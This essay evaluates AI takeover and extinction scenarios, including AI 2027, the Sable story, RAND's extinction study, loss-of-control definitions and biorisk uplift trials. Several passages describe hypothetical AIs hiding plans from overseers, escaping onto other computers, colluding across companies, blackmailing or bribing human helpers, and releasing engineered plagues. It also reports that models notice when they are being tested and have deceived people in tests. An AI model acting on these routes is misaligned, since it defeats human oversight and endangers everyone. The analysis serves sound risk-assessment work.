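Other commenters doubted that the copies would act together. One asked why AIs from different companies would trust each other. Karnofsky had suggested that they could open email accounts and write to one another, and the commenter wondered what would stop a human from pretending to be an AI and asking about the plans. Another pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed. Karnofsky replied that he was taking things one step at a time, and had argued only that AIs could defeat humanity if they were aimed at that goal. That is fair, but this condition assumes the coordination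 that the commenters doubted. His scenario works with less intelligent AIs, but it needs a very large number of them to conspire without anyone finding out in time.

Karnofsky expected people to give AI much of the access it would need by putting it in charge of company decisions, robots and perhaps weapons, because doing so is profitable. He granted that people could make things harder for misbehaving AIs by unplugging them. But he argued that the AIs could use money, blackmail or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and property for them. Humans have already done all of this to each other, so the appeal to existing means works well, at least on this point.

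### What current systems lack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official answer on whether a sufficiently capable AI exists. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published it in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, the report judged that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. The contributors disagreed about where this leads. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that some experts call loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

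Axios repeated the judgement in September and said AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems, and resisting attempts to shut it down. The list reasonably omits repairing power stations and making computer chips, because people could lose control of an AI that still depended on them for this work.

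"No" was a reasonable answer in February, but it is weaker now that the judgement is ten months old and companies have released much stronger models. The judgement also came with a warning that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, so a test may miss something a model can do. Researchers are still working out how to measure this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, includes loss-of-control risk assessment among its research priorities.

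### Who keeps the computers running?

Yudkowsky argues that a pandemic can't replace nanotechnology in his scenario because a superintelligence would need its own industry before it made sense to kill the humans "currently keeping its computers turned on". Molecular machines would supply that industry. So would algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight, if an AI could take them over and make them build computers. He was answering a LessWrong commenter who reported some success in explaining the danger by talking about engineered diseases, and who suggested that "ten pandemics a month is probably enough to get the point across". Yudkowsky was also nervous that talk of pandemics would make people think of movie plots in which humanity beats the disease, when he expects everyone to just fall over dead.

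He has a good point, and it counts against many of his own allies. Replacing the molecular machines with a plague strengthens the answer to the first question but weakens the answer to the fourth. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hostile superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of being able to build molecular machines, which would certainly keep it running. It has a 50 percent chance of being able to make a deadly enough plague, but then only a 10 percent chance of surviving without people. The AI is ten times as likely to be able to make the plague as the machines, but its chance of both having the weapon and surviving afterward is 5 percent in each case (0.05 × 1 and 0.5 × 0.1).

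Others in the discussion offered two ways around the problem. One was to keep some people alive. A commenter described a pandemic for which the AI controls the only treatment, which suppresses the disease without curing it. A small workforce, picked to cause little trouble, would maintain the AI's hardware and build it new industry while everyone else died. The commenter had tried this scenario on fewer than ten skeptical listeners, who seemed to find it more convincing and "less sci-fi" than nanotechnology, but their reaction is better evidence of what persuades people than of what an AI could do. Humanity would also be disempowered rather than extinct when the plague ended, and could not become extinct until the AI could replace its workers.

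The other proposed workaround was to use ordinary robots. Someone replied that existing robots controlled by a moderately smart AI could not rebuild a collapsed world economy. The commenter who had proposed robots then asked whether a superintelligence could do it, and was told that it probably could. The commenter concluded that an AI might attack long before it had nanotechnology. But this argument avoids assuming nanotechnology by assuming superintelligence, which Karnofsky had tried to do without.

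Many people think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, so they give very little weight to a scenario that needs both. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, described a scenario in a world where neither is possible. First, an AI secretly takes over one country with the help of humans who serve as its public face. Next, it builds an economy there that robots can run, including the chip factories, which he considered the hardest part. It attacks everyone else only after that, with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

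In Turchin's account, nanotechnology would be hidden, fast, and independent of human labor. Ordinary factories are visible, so other countries might bomb them before they were finished. An AI that runs in a few data centers is vulnerable to airstrikes and power cuts, and rival AIs have time to catch up while it builds. Turchin wrote that the robot economy would have to become comparable in size to the world economy, and he suggested that building it might take about a year, which seems much too short. *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent managers, and even then its robot economy doubles roughly once a year. At that rate, a robot economy that started at 1 percent of the world economy would take between six and seven years to match it, and people would probably notice it growing during that time.

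An AI may not need an economy as large as today's to survive without humans. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's argument, one commenter said that even an AI with control of every computer and phone, and a magic button that killed all humans, would have no clear way to win, because it would need robots that could run the entire economy. Another called this an overstatement, since the AI could get by for decades on existing chips, scrap metal and salvaged machines. The first commenter partly agreed, but thought that even a city-sized economy after the apocalypse would need many thousands of robots with human-like bodies, though probably no more than a million.

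In January 2026 Cotra made this question more precise by defining a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply and buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. This is more demanding than getting by on scrap for a few decades. She wrote that today's AIs clearly can't do this, but that she thought it more likely than not within ten years. She also noted that AI might take over the world while still depending on humans for physical work.

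The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. In their conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median guess was 50 years. They agreed that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but that these aren't very useful yet. Cotra mostly blames the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee also blames the hardware, especially the hands, the short battery life and the cost of repairs. Six years earlier, he had written about sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to become widespread, but they still aren't.

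They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in them vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it could take decades, because thousands of workers know what settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or else that AI will be good enough at learning by trial and error to work it out again. I'd be tempted to say the same of

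 most skilled trades, though nobody has tested either guess.

Cotra's most useful suggestion was that someone map the whole chain of production behind AI and track how many people it depends on. She guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could hope to bribe or coerce the people it needed. Lee doubted that it would fall so far, because someone has to be on site when a machine breaks, for example at a mine in Chile. Both said they would change their minds if robots improved and spread faster or slower than they expect. So people can watch at least this part of the scenario for years before any catastrophe.

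### Two published stories

The same four questions can show what a detailed story relies on. In the tables below, "existing" means people or AI systems have already done something equivalent, "partial" means they have done some of it or all of it on a much smaller scale, and "speculative" means nobody has. The labels are judgements about late 2026, and some are debatable.

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain lets its AIs take over its research. One of them secretly designs a successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's. The successor wins over the government and the armed forces, mostly by giving excellent advice. *AI 2027* says this would work even if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The United States and China open special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end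 of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs then make a secret deal with each other. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Late 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies take over AI research | Partial | AI does a growing share of the work, but people supervise it. |
| An AI secretly builds a successor loyal to itself | Speculative | Models have deceived people in tests, which is a long way short of this. |
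| The successor captures the government through advice | Partial | Human advisers have done it. Officials use AI but still make the decisions. |
| Factories make a million robots a month | Partial | Companies make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, about a thousandth as many. |
| Engineered pathogens kill nearly everyone | Partial | Pandemics have killed millions, never nearly everyone. |
| Drones kill the survivors | Partial | Armies use drones, but no fleet could search the whole world. |
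| The AI carries on alone | Speculative | It would still need tens of millions of people, by Cotra's guess. |

AI 2027 takes the AI's survival into account. In the short summary on its website, the AI releases the bioweapon only once it has enough robots. This is more coherent than a story in which the plague comes first, but it makes the killing depend on a robot industry that doesn't exist. The scenario's authors have since revised their dates in response to evidence. In 2026 their AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median estimate for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

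Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. In SuperSummary's account, Sable steals a copy of itself, gets money and computers through crime, and hires or befriends people who don't know what it is. To weaken humanity without losing the infrastructure it runs on, Sable then causes a plague of cancers that only AI-designed treatments can hold back. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and androids start to replace the missing workers. This resembles the LessWrong idea of a plague that keeps a workforce alive. Extinction comes later, after Sable makes itself superintelligent and invents nanotechnology.

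| Step in the Sable story | Late 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sable hides its plans from Galvanic | Partial | Models can often tell when someone is testing them, but Sable hides a months-long plan. |
| It escapes and runs on other computers | Partial | AI models have broken into other organizations' systems. Staying free and hidden for months is harder. |
| It gets money and human helpers | Existing | Criminals do this online, and AI agents can already send messages and spend money. |
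| A plague makes survivors depend on its treatments | Speculative | Some viruses cause cancer, but nobody has made one like this. |
| Androids replace dead workers | Partial | Humanoid robots exist, but can't yet do most human jobs. |
| Sable makes itself superintelligent | Speculative | Nobody has built a superintelligence by any method. |
| Molecular machines remake the planet | Speculative | Nobody has built these either. |

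Sable also starts with abilities that real AI companies' models lacked when the book came out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists several, including human-like long-term memory, reasoning in numbers that people can't read, and a single mind that gets better as it runs on more machines. AI in Context retold the story in a video, replacing most of these abilities with features of current models, and thought the plot still worked.

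Yudkowsky and Soares might say that assessing the individual steps misses the point. According to SuperSummary, they present only the ending as a real prediction. On the book's website, they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the story follows one arbitrary path among many that lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they acknowledge that the final chapter's technologies are speculative "in a sense", but they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics, whatever it built.

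That position is consistent, but it depends very little on existing means. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the story follows an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and could instead have had Sable become superintelligent almost at once, jumping from the start to the last chapter. That version would have left out the theft, the hired helpers and the plague.

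## Stating a scenario so that it can be proved wrong

A reader who finds a broken step in the Sable story hasn't refuted much, because Yudkowsky and Soares think many other paths lead to the same ending. Three researchers at RAND tried to set the question up so that a single scenario could settle it. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Vermeer also described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

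They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to wipe them out with any tool it might get hold of.

RAND's hypothesis states the skeptic's position in a form that can be proved wrong. Like "no swan is black", it would be refuted by one good counterexample, but no number of bad ones would prove it. Andrew Ng had complained that he couldn't prove AI wouldn't cause extinction. The hypothesis reverses that burden of proof, because it stands until somebody produces a scenario that works. This also makes the pessimists' job easier in one way, since they don't have to show that AI will kill everyone, or even that it probably will. But they do have to write down a scenario, so they can't just say that "a superintelligence would think of something".

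(The comparison with swans isn't perfect. Anyone can see that a swan is black, but somebody has to judge whether a scenario would work, and the word "conclusively" leaves open how sure they have to be.)

The team took three threats commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each. They counted only complete extinction, so if civilization collapsed but some people survived, the AI had failed. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so their results don't address Barnett's doubt that an AI would want to kill anyone.

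### What the numbers rule out

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The RAND team assumed an AI could launch them all and concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

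A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave one in 10,000 alive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even if a disease infected everyone, it would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million to leave under 5,000 survivors. But the RAND team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that was nearly 100 percent lethal, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that the AI would also have to reach communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. In the full report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, the team wrote that they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction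 risk and couldn't rule it out.

They didn't think ordinary global warming would be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. But factories can already make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. By the team's calculation, a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

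The nuclear result is the most useful for judging the reply from existing means. Yudkowsky offered molecular machines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, whereas RAND's estimate is roughly an upper bound on what the world's present nuclear arsenal could do, whoever controls it. The estimate already assumes that the AI gets past the safeguards, which is where great intelligence might help. An AI could try to build more warheads, but it would then need factories and materials, and the scenario would no longer depend only on existing weapons.

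These limits are less reassuring if an AI combines methods. A disease that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 82 million alive, which is far from extinction. But the team acknowledged that such a disease might be enough to lead to extinction if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centers followed it. They added that a small surviving population would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

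It is hard to tell whether the team's hypothesis survived. In the full report, they called the greenhouse gas scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but also wrote that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about. In the article, Vermeer says only that extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to achieve. The team had found a physically sufficient means of extinction, but had no agreed way to decide whether the AI's part in it was conclusive.

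The hardest part of that scenario for the AI would probably be keeping it secret. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that somebody seemed to be making CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone and traps heat. They could tell because the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. The extra emissions came to about 13,000 tons a year, and the few hundred megatons in the scenario is more than 10,000 times as much. Measuring the air would give little warning if the AI stockpiled the gas first, as The Sociable describes, but inspectors could then notice the very large industry needed to make it. Vermeer recommends restricting these gases, which would make the scenario harder to carry out whatever the AI wanted.

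### Four requirements as four questions

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that has all four, perhaps without meaning to. Each of the four things raises a question that people could investigate now.

| What the AI would need | Question | Observable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Will an AI that thinks nobody is watching pursue a plan it expects to kill people? | What it does in simulations that it can't tell from real work |
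| Control of key physical systems | Which weapons, factories and robots could an AI operate without a person's approval? | An audit of what is connected to what, and the results of authorized break-in attempts |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Can an AI get strangers to do a long physical job without its overseers noticing? | How often it succeeds, and how often monitors catch it, when the job is harmless |
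| The ability to survive without human maintainers | How long would its computers run if nobody looked after them? | How long a data center and its power supply last in a trial with no staff |

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers 22 language models and divides existential risk into seven dimensions, including power seeking, self-replication and loss of human agency. A higher score means that a model is more likely to give an unsafe response. These measurements are much better than none. But because no score marks the point at which extinction becomes possible, the results can give reason to worry or mild reassurance, but they can't refute a claim about extinction.

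The answer to the question about physical systems changes over time. RAND has warned separately that there may one day be millions of robots that are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Someone could count the robots that accept updates over the internet and find out who can send them.

If all four requirements are necessary, a skeptic only has to show that one is missing. The chance that an AI meets all four can't be higher than the chance that it meets the least likely one, whether or not the requirements are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that any AI will be able to outlast its human maintainers by 2035. That person can't consistently put the chance of AI causing extinction by then above 5 percent, however likely the AI is to meet the other three requirements.

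But I doubt that all four are necessary in every scenario.

The team includes the last one because, even after society started to collapse, the AI would have to take further action to kill the survivors. That makes sense for a plague. But greenhouse gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the last computer had stopped, and The Sociable lists manufacturing, concealment and intent as the minimum capabilities for that scenario. An AI that didn't care about its own future might therefore not need the ability to survive.

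The need for an objective is also open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe doesn't require any intention to harm people. A system might do enormous damage while pursuing a badly specified goal, or while working exactly as a malicious user wants. Vermeer wrote that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the Sienickis count not only extinction but also the permanent collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes, and they agree that killing every member of a scattered population would take some additional mechanism. An AI might also knowingly kill everyone to achieve another goal, in which case extinction would be an objective only as a step toward that goal.

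### Control instead of extinction

A month after the RAND report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that the report had missed the main danger. It first objected that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. In the Observatory's view, the team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they were.

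Three failed scenarios can't prove that every scenario fails. But the Observatory was free to offer a fourth, and one good scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. A commenter on LessWrong made much the same point and asked for an example of a strategy an AI could use.

The Observatory's other objection is better. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered:

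1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01 percent

On this view, an AI has to kill only enough people to break the resistance of the rest. Once in control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also pointed out that RAND's team treated two of the ways AI might lead to nuclear war as serious risks, and judged them not existential only because some people would survive. Those survivors might still be unable to stop an AI from taking control.

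Rotterdam is a weak basis for a general rule, though. The Dutch were already losing to an invading army, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Between September 1940 and May 1941, German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians out of a population of about 47 million, which is over six times the Dutch share, and Britain fought on. Applied to today's world population, the Dutch share comes to about a million deaths. Covid-19 killed several times that many, but there was nobody to surrender to. The number of deaths is a poor guide to what matters, which is whether an AI could make a threat that people believed and couldn't resist.

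*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is a more systematic collection of reference classes for AI takeover, which are groups of past cases that can serve as a starting point for a forecast. Superhuman AI has no real precedent, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, but a group that included the countries that fought on would still be a better guide than one city.

The Observatory also suggested that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs so well that they wouldn't resist, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed. It conceded that all of this was speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it, which it called an "inherently frustrating property" of the subject. The concession is honest, but it grants much of what the critics have been saying, since these scenarios offer nothing as countable as the warheads in RAND's analysis.

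One commenter complained that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost". That seems a little unfair, since many people who worry about AI have always worried about control. But a proponent who brings it in should say that the claim has changed, because critics can no longer answer it by showing that some people would survive a nuclear war, and the proponent doesn't have to show that a plague could kill nearly everyone.

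A claim that humans will lose control of AI is harder to test than a claim that AI will kill people, mostly because control is harder to define than death. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the AI was adequately constrained.

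People might also fail to notice that they are losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that this could happen through small changes that nobody detects until human authority is already gone. It calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without such a definition, a proponent and a skeptic could cite the same facts, one to argue that control was already slipping and the other to argue that people were just using good tools.

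*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is more concrete. It grades incidents by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that fall short of the economic damage the US government uses to define a national-level event. People can check whether damage has reached a dollar threshold. But the economy might grow quickly while people lose control of it, especially if they hand decisions to AI because it decides better. A measure based on economic damage could therefore miss the case that is hardest to notice.

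It is also hard to show that a loss of control is permanent, because a country that has been unable to overrule its AI systems for ten years might still manage it in the eleventh. But people can test claims about control and survive, which they couldn't do with claims about extinction. For example, a government can switch off an AI system it relies on and see whether its staff can still do the work for a week.

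### Measuring the steps in between

Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing the steps that come before a catastrophe, since nobody can run an experiment that ends in extinction. They suggest three probabilities that researchers could try to measure:

- the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behavior in time
- the chance that they manage to stop it, if they detect it in time
- the chance that essential functions survive or recover, if a specified disruption happens anyway

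For each one, researchers would have to say which tasks and which AI system they were testing, how long they would watch, and what would count as success. Detection is "in time" only if people can still respond.

Some made-up numbers show how this would work. Suppose people detect the behavior in time 90 percent of the time and then stop it 80 percent of the time, that every case they miss or fail to stop causes a disaster, and that humanity recovers from 95 percent of such disasters. The chance that one episode ends in permanent loss is:

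(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × 0.05 = 0.28 × 0.05 = 1.4 percent

If a realistic exercise then showed that people detect the behavior only half the time, the figure would rise to 3 percent. If instead the chance of recovery were 50 percent rather than 95, the figure would rise to 14 percent. Exercises can measure detection fairly well, but nobody can measure recovery from a disaster on that scale. The Sienickis acknowledge this and warn that recovery from local incidents doesn't directly show how civilization would cope with a far larger one.

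They also separate permanent outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome, given catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 5 percent chance that, if it happens, it does permanent damage. Together these give a 0.5 percent chance of permanent damage from a catastrophe. If there is also a 2 percent chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any disaster, the total is 2.5 percent. Four-fifths of that comes from the gradual loss of control, which RAND didn't study. A proof that no weapon could kill everyone would not change that 2 percent.

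The paper is more careful than most writing on the subject, and it explicitly rejects the idea that catastrophe is inevitable. Its main weakness is that in more than 80 pages it neither estimates any of these probabilities nor names a result that would count against the risk. RAND's team, by contrast, committed to a bold hypothesis and some numbers, but ran into difficulty over what would refute it. A good test needs a bold claim about a measurable step.

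### A template for a testable claim

Public estimates of the risk usually omit details needed to test them. Axios reported that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, had put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". As quoted, neither estimate includes a date or a definition of doom.

AI companies have had to be more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Meta describes who might misuse a model, which tasks they would use it for, and what other tools they might need. It then tests whether the model would "uniquely enable" an essential part of the scenario. This is a sensible shortcut, because the scenario fails if the attackers can't complete an essential part. The evaluation still faulted Meta for not identifying the steps precisely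 enough. These scenarios are also about people misusing AI, so a claim about misaligned AI needs a different actor.

A testable claim should state six things. The table fills them in for one claim about a step toward extinction and one about control. The dates and thresholds are only illustrations.

| | A step toward extinction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An AI system directing robots, with no human help | AI systems that a country has chosen to rely on |
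| Means | Robots and spare parts that anyone can buy | The country's dependence on their work |
| Step | The AI keeps its own computers running | People become unable to take the work back |
| Threshold | One data center and its power supply, for a year | The national electricity grid, for 30 days |
| Date | A trial that begins by the end of 2030 | The end of 2035 |
| Refuting result | The best available system fails the trial | A country that relies on these systems switches them off for 30 days, and the power stays on |

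The first claim is that by the end of 2030 an AI will be able to begin a year of running a data center and its power supply without human help. If the best system fails, any scenario in which the AI has to keep running after its maintainers are dead becomes less likely in the near future, though the failure might not affect the greenhouse gas scenario. If the AI passes, it has met a modest version of one of RAND's four requirements, which is still far from being able to kill everyone.

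The second claim is that by the end of 2035, no country that relies on AI to run its grid will be able to run it without AI for 30 days. A single country could refute this by doing so. If every country that tried failed, that would be strong evidence of dependence, though people might still find a way to end that dependence later.

Proponents could reasonably object that other steps matter more or that 2030 is too soon, and they can change the entries as long as they do so before the trial. Skeptics should fill in the table too. If RAND's team had specified beforehand how much of the work an AI must be able to do to count as a conclusive threat, they could have said whether the greenhouse gas scenario refuted their hypothesis.

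## Testing the engineered-pandemic route

Proponents most often choose disease as the weapon. It kills nearly everyone in *AI 2027* and a tenth of humanity in the Sable story, and Yoshua Bengio and Noah Smith have both lost sleep over it. Disease suits these scenarios because it multiplies and spreads from person to person, so whoever releases it doesn't need an army or missiles. Anthropic says it studies this danger partly because the materials and equipment are getting cheaper and more standardized.

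Parts of the route have precedents. Several states have run biological weapons programs. The largest was the Soviet Union's, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret for years after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In civilian laboratories, scientists have built viruses from published genetic sequences. They have also altered viruses to learn what might make them more dangerous, and the US government, worried about this work, paused funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017.

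Nobody has made a disease that could kill nearly everyone, but this is weaker evidence against the engineered-pandemic route than it looks, because a state has little use for a weapon that would also kill its own people. A misaligned AI can't catch a disease, so it wouldn't have that reason to hold back, though it might still need people to maintain its computers.

The route combines five claims, and evidence can reach each of them separately:

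1. AI knows the relevant science.
2. AI help lets novices do the laboratory work.
3. AI can design something worse than what already exists.
4. Existing defenses fail.
5. The result is extinction and not mass death.

Much of the evidence is about uplift, which is how much better people are measured to perform with AI than without it. The group without AI can normally use the internet, since they would use it anyway. If 10 in 100 people finish a task with a search engine, and 20 in 100 finish it when they also have AI, AI has doubled the success rate.

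Uplift mostly measures what people could do by misusing an obedient AI. A misaligned superintelligence wouldn't have to rely on novices, because it could hire professionals and lie to them about the work's purpose. So the route could still be open even if the second claim is false.

### What the models know

The best-known test of the first claim is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped create in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and gives four to ten statements about it. To get credit, a person or a model must pick every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent.

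That score looks very low because a question counts as correct only if the test-taker judges all six statements correctly. If mistakes on different statements are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78 percent of the time will get all six right only about 22 percent of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225). To score 56 percent, they would have to judge about 91 percent of the statements correctly.

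GPT-6 Astra scores 56 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 58 percent. Astra doesn't beat experts at everything, though. On 108 open-ended questions about fixing faulty laboratory instructions, it scored 41 percent, or 45 percent if its refusals count as correct. The threshold was 54 percent, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19.

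Skeptics used to say that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio gave the good answer that asking a question and getting everything put together is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The first claim looks true, at least for knowledge that fits into exam questions. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the text-only questions to assess another model.

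### Plans on paper

Studies by RAND and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 found that the AI of the time gave people little or no measurable help in planning a biological attack.

By May 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic had given people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 participants. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that people who had Claude Opus 4, its newest model, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

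With groups that small, one or two unusually able people could change the average a lot. But the Institute found no comparable trial at the other six companies it looked at, so this was better evidence than any of them had.

Anthropic later ran a similar test with 33 PhD-level biologists and reported it in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the graders considered none of their plans fully workable.

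Novices can gain even more on written tests. Scale AI's *LLM novice uplift* summarizes a study in which people with no training in biology answered questions from eight benchmarks. Those who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat trained experts on several of the benchmarks. The models' refusals didn't seem to keep much information from them. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't getting or using everything the models could provide.

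### In the laboratory

The best test of the second claim was a laboratory experiment in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks together stood in for making a virus, though the virus involved was a kind that doesn't cause disease. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had the internet. The other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Neither group received training, and the judges didn't know which group had produced the results.

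Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent). Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected 12 percent and 27 percent.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success a little, but it probably didn't triple it.

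The trial was too small to settle much, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only a 36 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result. A null result was therefore 64 percent likely even if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 percent likely if AI made no difference. Suppose someone thought beforehand that these two possibilities were equally likely. After the null result, the probability that AI doubles the odds should be:

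(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40 percent

If the first possibility were that AI triples the odds, it would produce a null result only 27 percent of the time, and its probability after a null result would be about 22 percent. So the null result is weak evidence against a modest effect and somewhat stronger evidence against a large one.

### How both results can be true

The models in the laboratory trial were already beating experts on biology benchmarks, but benchmark questions leave out much of the work a novice has to do. The expert who wrote the question has already noticed what matters in the experiment and described it in the right words. A novice has to do this alone and then judge whether the model's answer is good. On one task, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

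Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing or watching and can't easily write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, had already questioned whether the companies' tests measured the right thing.

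The skeptics have some historical support. In the early 1990s, a wealthy Japanese cult that included trained scientists tried to make biological weapons and failed. But one result of the trial counts against relying heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it requires such knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

The exam scores support the claim that AI can answer questions about the science, but the laboratory result weakens the claim that it lets untrained people do the work. Neither is much evidence about what a competent professional could do with an AI's instructions, since a professional would ask better questions and catch more of its mistakes. There doesn't seem to be any published laboratory trial with experienced biologists, which is strange, because they are the most likely to make something dangerous.

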